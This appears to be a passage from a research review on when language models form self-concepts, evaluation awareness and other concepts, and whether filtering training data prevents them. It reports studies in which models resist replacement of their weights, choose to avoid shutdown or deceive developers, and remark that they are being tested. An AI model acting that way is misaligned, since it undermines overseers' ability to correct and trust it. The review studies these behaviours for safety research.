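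When a model uses "I" for itself, it is still unclear what the word refers to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight chat models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Models trained to identify as their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights, but their willingness to accept other changes shifted much less. This shows that fine-tuning can change what "I" refers to, but it does not show what the word refers to during pretraining.

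As for being tested, a model can recognise that a text looks like an exam without representing that it is the one taking it.

### Marking the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the "this text is mine" concept in 25 open-weight chat models. They put the same text in a message from the assistant (A), the user (U) or the system (S), which usually carries the developer's instructions. Writing D for the distance between two versions' activations, they calculated

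R = D(U, S) / ½[D(A, U) + D(A, S)]

If the user and system versions are 1 apart and the assistant version is 4 away from both, R is 0.25, so the assistant version stands out. A layer counted as marking the model's own messages if, in at least 80% of 75 test texts, R was lower than the matching ratios for the other two roles.

Thirteen models had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. Seven of these could also identify their own messages, and no model without the mark could. The team then replaced the values along eight directions per layer with those from the user version. In all six models they tested, this nearly eliminated claims of authorship, but the models still answered questions about the message's content correctly.

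The mark follows the role label rather than authorship, since the model had not necessarily written the text. It can also depend on small formatting details. The chat template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When the model answered without reasoning first, removing that block lowered its average probability of claiming its own messages from 79% to 10%.

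Two older Qwen models with the same architecture lack the mark, so it must depend on training. Li and colleagues suspect that it forms when reinforcement learning rewards a model for distinguishing its own actions from other text, and they propose comparing checkpoints to test this. Applying the test during pretraining would be harder, because a model that has not learned the chat format may treat the assistant as another character in a dialogue.

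### Crosscoder evidence from chat training

The closest crosscoder evidence comes from the Gemma 2 2B models that Minder and colleagues compared. Feature 2138, a chat-specific feature in their BatchTopK crosscoder, responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, and is most active on questions about Gemma itself. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?"

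That comparison changes the pronoun, the tense and the kind of question at once, so the feature could represent "this question is about me" or respond to any personal question addressed to someone. Testing the feature on "When were you scared?" in an interview with a human character would help distinguish these possibilities.

Other chat-specific features concern the limits of the model's knowledge, false statements by the user, requests to rewrite text and reasons for refusing. Many seem to represent how a chatbot should respond more than what it is. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone moved the predictions towards the chat model's at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did.

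Even if a feature is truly chat-specific, the base model may already have represented the same concept in another direction or on other kinds of text. The result therefore suggests only that the feature for personal questions did not exist in the same form at the end of pretraining.

### Traits and roles learned from characters

Pretraining checkpoints provide better evidence about character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They described a character called Alex as either harmful or harmless, then had the model continue a story in which, for example, Alex finds a wallet. To get a direction for "evil", they subtracted the average activations on the harmless continuations from those on the harmful ones. They found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way. They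 tested each direction by adding it to the model's activations and scoring the text it then generated.

The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The one for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. The directions could have formed earlier than these dates, because the method needs a model that can already write coherently. In the study of six emotions, by contrast, the anger direction needed 48% of pretraining, so dates from steering seem to depend heavily on the model and method.

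The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the chat model made from OLMo 3. Chat training therefore seems to reuse traits that the model learned from text about characters. The experiment does not show when, or whether, the base model applies any of these traits to itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a similar continuity for roles. In the chat version of Gemma 2 27B, the main differences among hundreds of roles lay along nearly the same directions as in the base version. The team measured both versions using the chat model's answers, which may have made them look more alike. Steering base models along the direction that separates the default assistant from other roles mostly promoted helpful human roles, such as consultants and coaches. This result is evidence that pretraining supplies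 material for the assistant role, but not that the base model represents itself as an AI.

### Recognising its own text and activations

OLMo 3 is useful for studying what fine-tuning adds because Ai2 released versions from several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training, done here with DPO, uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that pass a program's check.

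Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured whether the 32-billion-weight model reacts differently to its own writing. They used the entropy of its next-token predictions,

H = −Σ p ln p

which is lower when the model is more certain. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.

The base model was about equally certain when reading its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more certain when reading its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it was also more certain when reading its own text in the user's turn and without any chat format, and reinforcement learning increased this difference further.

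Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that a model's outputs never affect its inputs during pretraining, so pretraining doesn't reward it for recognising them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models can identify their own text while base models cannot. But recognising a familiar style may be enough to identify the text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the direction that the chat model used to recognise its own text responded positively to helpful, upbeat writing and negatively to rude words and jargon.

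Recognising a change in its own activations is a different ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been injected.

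In OLMo 3.1 32B, which shares its base model with OLMo 3, neither the base nor the supervised version could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The version after preference training was the first that could, with a detection rate 9.8 percentage points higher on trials with an injection. Applying preference training to the base model without supervised fine-tuning gave a difference of 8.4 points. The ability therefore first appeared in fine-tuning, although it may build on structure from pretraining.

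### Remarks about being tested in OLMo 3

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked what the 32-billion-parameter model writes about being tested. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks. The prompts included harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards. A second language model checked whether the reasoning before each answer mentioned that the situation might be a test.

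They applied this to five pretraining checkpoints, from step 0 to step 656,000. At the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of reasoning traces mentioned a test. The early checkpoints are hard to interpret because the model could not yet produce the required format. The share of responses with a properly closed reasoning section rose from 0% to 68% over pretraining. The lack of remarks about a test at step 0 is therefore not evidence of what the model does or doesn't represent.

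The 1.2% figure also covers only the main stage of pretraining. In the comparison with later stages, the released base model starts at about 15%. That model had been trained further on selected text and on long documents, and an informal follow-up attributed most of the increase to the long documents. Remarks about tests can therefore become common before any chat training, depending on the data.

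The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning and fell sharply with preference training. It rose again with reinforcement learning, by about 1.5 times on average between steps 50 and 2,300. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked for a cause by comparing the training answers given for 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the supervised and the preference data.

| Training answers | Written by | Share that mention a test |
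|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| Preferred answers | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| Rejected answers | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

The 21% offers a simple explanation for the first rise, which is that the model imitated another model's remarks. The fall is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred answers without such remarks. But DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and the preferred answers mentioned tests five times as often as the rejected ones. Other differences between the answers may have mattered more. A similar comparison is not possible for the last rise because the responses generated during reinforcement learning are not public.

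### Why remarks can lag behind representations

A model may represent that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested this in OLMo 3 7B and 32B in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts, such as a prompt that begins "You are talking to a real user" paired with one that begins "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used this direction to separate ordinary user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark.

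The direction already separated the two groups in the base models, and separated them better after supervised fine-tuning. But fewer than 1% of the base models' outputs showed any sign of awareness of a test, compared with 3 to 4% after supervised fine-tuning. The base models' rate is far below the 15% in the other study, probably because the prompts differed and the base models here answered without a reasoning section.

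A model may leave such information out of its writing because it lacks the format or habit of commenting on a prompt, or because the information has little effect on the next token. Fine-tuning can also suppress reports. In the injected-thought experiment, removing the direction that drives refusals from Gemma's chat version raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A model may also write remarks about tests before it can recognise a test, because it is imitating such remarks.

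However, the evidence for an early representation of being tested is weaker than the separation suggests. For individual prompts, the direction's score correlated at best weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model made a remark. Benchmark questions also differ from user requests in style and format, so a base model could separate the prompts by recognising exam-like text, without representing itself. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes classified more than 94% of ordinary requests as tests when they were in a benchmark's format. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that directions from contrasting prompts predicted a marker of such awareness about as well as chance.

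*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found that they fell into three weakly related groups: detecting a test behaviourally, representing it internally and reacting to safety-related wording. Finding when one of these emerges in pretraining would therefore not establish when the others do.

### What is known about pretraining

Researchers have dated when some character traits appear during pretraining and counted a small number of remarks about tests. They have not established when a model forms a general concept of AI, or whether a base model ever links that concept to itself. The clearest signs of such a link are that a model recognises its own text and detects changes in its activations, and in the OLMo models these signs first appeared after pretraining.

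A crosscoder fitted to checkpoints from late pretraining through each stage of fine-tuning could test whether these abilities build on older features. Its training text would need matched passages in which "I" refers to a human, to a fictional AI and to the model. If the link first forms during fine-tuning, removing text about AI from the pretraining data would not be enough to prevent it.

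## Whether restricting the training data delays or prevents a concept

Suppose developers remove all text about deception from a training set, and the finished model fails a test of whether it understands deception. The concept may never have formed. It may be delayed, and would form with longer training. It may have formed weakly, with little effect on the output. Or it may have formed normally without showing in the answers, as when Pythia's hidden states encoded plural subjects before the model produced the right verb.

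A single training run cannot distinguish between these four outcomes, because it doesn't show what the same model would have learned from the full text. Comparing existing models is not much better. Among the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested on false beliefs, accuracy rose with the number of weights, while the amount of training text had no reliable effect of its own. But those models also differed in the content of their training text and in how their developers had trained them.

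The alternative is to train matched models that differ only in which text was removed from their training data. Several teams have done this or something close to it. Most measured behaviour and a few used probes, but none used a sparse dictionary to look for the removed concept.

### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on data that included text about hazardous biology and some on data filtered to remove it. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

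The team tested behaviour with questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. When they scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models performed at about chance, with no visible loss of general knowledge. Multiple-choice questions were less reliable, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice test. The team therefore excluded questions that models could answer from the choices alone.

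Fine-tuning gave better evidence about which of the four outcomes had occurred. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. This method scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, so the model had learned the material but could no longer express it. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' answers. The filtered models therefore seem to have learned the material only weakly or not at all.

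The filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so they had not lost the concepts needed to understand the subject. The filter seems to have removed specific facts but left the general biology that makes sense of them, so this is only weak evidence that filtering could remove a concept as broad as "person".

### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the same model size and amount of text to study the effect of training on text about AI. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, and flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

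The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data, at about 1% of the training text, had a larger effect than filtering, lowering the rate to 9% on the first set and 6% on the second.

This experiment shows that text about AI changes a model's predictions of how an AI will behave, but not that the filtered model lacked the concept of an AI. The filter was meant to leave basic knowledge of AI in place, and the team measured only the choice between two answers. A model without that concept could still pick the answer that sounds more honest. The reported error bars cover variation across prompt wordings, not across repeated training runs.

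### Removing a grammatical construction

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because a parser can find nearly every example of a construction. In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove all sentences with the construction and then test whether the model assigns higher probability to correct examples of it than to incorrect ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a range of constructions usually lowered accuracy only a little, in both transformers and an older type of network. The models apparently learned the missing rules from related sentences.

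In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with more training text. They trained pairs of GPT-2 models from the same initial weights on up to 5.6 billion tokens, whereas the earlier studies used about 100 million or fewer. One construction involved words such as "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". The table gives the share of 100 sentence pairs on which each model preferred the correct version.

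| Training tokens | Full text | Construction removed |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34% | 18% |
| 130 million | 41% | 26% |
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 46% |
| 5.6 billion | 86% | 54% |

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that removing the construction from the training data brought accuracy down to about chance (50%) in the two largest runs. But the filtered models' accuracy, in the right-hand column, also rises throughout. With 5.6 billion tokens, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered model with 130 million. The filtered model may have been learning the construction late from indirect evidence, or losing an early bias towards the wrong sentence. Only longer runs could show which. The team trained one pair of models per row, and the order of the text differed within each pair.

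Facts were harder to remove than grammar. For models trained on Wikipedia, the team tested 3,221 facts that each link two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each pair of names occurred together at least ten times. The full model answered about 660 (20.5%) correctly. For each of these, the team removed every sentence that contained both names, and sentences with only one if that name was fairly rare. The filtered model got 261 of the facts wrong but still answered the other 400 or so correctly. Some of those answers may be good guesses, since removing "Warsaw" also removes a wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

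### Frequency and learning time

Most filters make a subject rarer without eliminating it, so their effect depends on how many examples a model needs to learn it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this for 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. For each kind, they looked for a single linear formula that turns the model's representation of the country into its representation of the city. They tested the formula by using it to edit the country's representation and checking whether the model then named a different city. Because this test changes the model's hidden states, it gives stronger evidence than a probe.

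The formula worked almost every time for groups in which the two names in a pair had occurred together, on average, at least about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Across eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, the formula's success depended on this count rather than on the stage of training.

If a concept emerges once the model has seen enough examples, filtering out some of them delays it. Suppose two names occur together once every 100 million tokens, and a model must see them together 1,000 times to form the concept. It would reach that count after 100 billion tokens. A filter that removes 90% of these occurrences would postpone that to 1 trillion tokens, and a researcher who stopped training at 500 billion would conclude that filtering had prevented the concept.

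This extrapolation holds only if frequency causes the representation to form, but Merullo and colleagues observed only a correlation. Frequent facts may also be simpler or occur in more varied contexts. A model can also know facts that fall below the threshold. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation names had occurred together only about 21 times on average and the linear formula worked in 44% of tests.

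A rare concept can also form weakly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B on cleaned web text mixed with text from the forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the total. They then trained linear probes on each attention head to recognise toxic text. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate with 25% 4chan text than with none, although more heads became especially good at the task. The model trained without 4chan therefore still represented toxicity to a considerable extent. It had also trained on about a fifth less text in total, which may explain part of the gap.

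In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, the same team found that the direction of a rare feature overlapped more with those of other features. If this also happens in language models, a crosscoder would have particular trouble giving a weakly formed concept its own feature.

### How a removed concept can come back

A model can still learn about a restricted concept from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences most influenced the facts that their Wikipedia model lost when they filtered its data. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. Removing direct statements of a fact therefore leaves much of the relevant text in place.

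The same problem would affect attempts to remove the concept of belief from training data. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, discuss training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then testing their reasoning about mental states. The experiment would be useful, but a story can convey a false belief without either word. If David goes to the garage for wine that someone has moved to the fridge, a reader can infer that he believes the wine is still in the garage.

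Text on the removed subject can also leak past the filter, as has happened with models trained on historical text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-weight model, on 54 billion tokens of English published before the First World War. In behavioural tests, the model assigned lower probability to descriptions of later events, as it should, but one version showed knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both leaks to long-running serials that the library had dated by their first volume.

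Such leaks are rare in the test results. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, the versions of TypewriterLM recognised 0.3% to 0.6% of events after 1913. But they recognised only 6% to 21% of earlier events, even though their training text covers that period, so failing to recognise a later event is weak evidence that it was absent from the training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists other models with cutoff dates, including Ranke-4B, with versions ending between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. These models could help researchers study concepts tied to a period, such as modern AI, but not concepts of people, because people appear in text from every period. None of them is similar to a model trained only on mathematics and code.

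Even a very good filter would leave many examples of a common concept. If a concept occurs once per 10,000 tokens, a training set of 500 billion tokens contains 50 million examples. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves 500,000. To leave fewer than 1,000, it would have to miss fewer than one in 50,000. The thresholds for facts may not apply to concepts of people or minds, but they suggest how thorough a filter might have to be.

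Later training is the third way a model can learn what filtering removed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, the models remained resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of what the models had processed in pretraining.

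In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much effort recovery takes. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model became clearly worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but no worse on other proteins. Linear probes that predict which parts of a viral protein touch each other scored only 2.8 percentage points lower. The model had evidently learned much of what it needed from non-viral proteins, so it still had some weak knowledge of viral ones.

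Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Restoring performance also became more expensive, but fine-tuning the largest model on viral proteins still did so for at most about $80 of computing time, less than 0.5% of the computation used to train it.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally restore a concept that was removed from the pretraining data. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked self-reference across 66 checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 and then through later training. Supervised fine-tuning made first-person statements as an AI the default. A developer who removed AI from the pretraining data and then trained the model to act as an AI assistant would therefore reintroduce the subject.

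### A crosscoder test with two matched runs

A crosscoder could show whether a restricted model forms the same features as an unrestricted one, and when. The full test would have five steps:

1. Train two models from the same initial weights. Wherever the unrestricted run processes a passage on the chosen subject, the restricted run gets a passage of equal length on something else. All other text is the same and comes at the same step.
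2. Save 32 checkpoints from each run, at the same steps.
3. Run new text, including passages on the removed subject, through all 64 checkpoints and record the activations at one layer.
4. Scale the activations to the same average length and fit one crosscoder to all 64 sets.
5. For each feature, compare the decoder norms in the two runs.

With 24,576 features and models as wide as Pythia-160M (768 dimensions), this crosscoder would have about 2.4 billion weights, half as many as the largest one Ge and colleagues trained.

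Removing a subject from the training data works best when the subject is narrow. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) deleted only 0.22% of sentences to remove one type of English question. Removing all mentions of people would mean replacing so much text that the two training runs would also differ in vocabulary, style and many other subjects. Any difference in features could then have several causes.

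The four outcomes should produce different results in the restricted run. The relearning test in the last column measures how much of the removed text the model needs before it performs as well as the unrestricted one.

| Outcome | Decoder norm | Probe | Behaviour | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never forms | Near zero throughout | No better than controls | Fails | Slow |
| Forms late | Rises at a later step | Improves at a later step | Improves later, if at all | Depends on the checkpoint |
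| Forms weakly | Stays below the unrestricted run | Between controls and the unrestricted run | Partly succeeds | Faster |
| Forms but is not expressed | Similar in both runs | Similar in both runs | Fails | Fastest |

### Why the crosscoder alone cannot settle it

The text used to fit the crosscoder must include the subject that was removed from the restricted run's training data. Otherwise the concept would rarely be active even in the unrestricted run, so the dictionary would be unlikely to include it and the two runs would look alike. The passages should be new to both models, so that the unrestricted model doesn't differ merely because it has memorised them.

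Some evidence suggests that the choice of crosscoder training text can matter less. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found much the same differences when that text left out the fine-tuning data. But many of those differences also affected behaviour on other subjects, whereas a concept active only on the removed subject would not appear in the remaining text.

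Including text on the subject creates another problem, because the restricted model has never seen such text. The unrestricted run alone can activate a shared feature, just as late checkpoints can in a single run. Suppose a feature for beliefs has an activation of 6 on some passage, and the unrestricted run contributes all of that activation. The crosscoder uses the same 6 to reconstruct the restricted run's activations, and fits that run's decoder vector to whatever those activations have in common on such passages. The common part might be only a reaction to unfamiliar wording, but the restricted run would still get a decoder norm well above zero, and the concept would appear to have formed there.

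Conversely, a norm near zero could come from shrinkage or splitting. Researchers would need several controls to rule out these errors:

- Probes trained separately on each run, with labels that do not come from the crosscoder, would test whether the restricted model can tell the removed concept from similar ones. Passages that are equally unfamiliar but concern something else would show whether the probe only detects novelty.
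- A third run with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed would show how much two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the subject. Adding its 32 checkpoints would bring the crosscoder to 3.6 billion weights.
- Repeating both the model training and the crosscoder training with several seeds would show how much the dates vary by chance.
- In the relearning test, researchers would compare the removed concept with one of similar difficulty that neither run had encountered. Fast relearning alone is not enough, because a model can learn a new concept quickly from related ones.

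### Reserving features for each run

The matched-run test would also face the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, removed part of this bias by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some features belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest (S) are shared. The reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢDᴬᵢ, over the features in A and S

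x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢDᴮᵢ, over the features in B and S

The encoders are divided the same way, so model B can neither activate nor use a feature in A. In the matched-run test, A would cover all 32 checkpoints of the unrestricted run and B all 32 of the restricted run. If each got 5% of the features, it would have about 1,230 of its own. A feature in B could not be a side effect of the unrestricted run's activity, but a shared feature still could.

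Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to represent all the concepts, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. With every method, the dictionary learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, so stopping its training early could make the two runs look more alike than they are.

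They then compared two separately trained chat models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, whose feature directions need not match. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen. Amplifying it made Qwen's answers more like propaganda, and suppressing it made them more candid. All three dictionaries trained with different seeds contained this feature, but narrower ones, such as a feature for the status of Hong Kong, appeared less consistently.

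Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that an exclusive feature does not mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama may represent the Party's positions in some other way. They also had trouble in early experiments on closely related models, where one concept can appear as two matching exclusive features, one in each model. Two runs from the same initial weights are identical at step 0, so the matched-run test could easily have this problem. Researchers would have to search the two runs' reserved features for pairs that are active on the same passages.

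### Whether anyone has run the test

No published study appears to have fitted a crosscoder to checkpoints from matched training runs with and without a subject in the data. Nor does anyone seem to have fitted one to just the final checkpoints, although O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues have released their models. A crosscoder for one filtered and one unfiltered model of that size would need only about 400 million weights with the same number of features. It could show whether the model trained without most writing about AI still has features for AI, but not when any feature emerged.

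The cost of the full test depends on the concept. Training a model like Pythia-160M on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 240 hours on one H100 processor and costs about $1,000, at the efficiency and prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Models of that size learn nouns for people and subject-verb agreement, so removing a grammatical construction or a class of nouns would be an affordable first experiment. They do not learn to track false beliefs, which Rivière and colleagues saw only in much larger models late in pretraining. Testing that concept would require runs on the scale of those by Tice and colleagues, which took about 20,000 H100-hours each, or around $80,000 at the same price.
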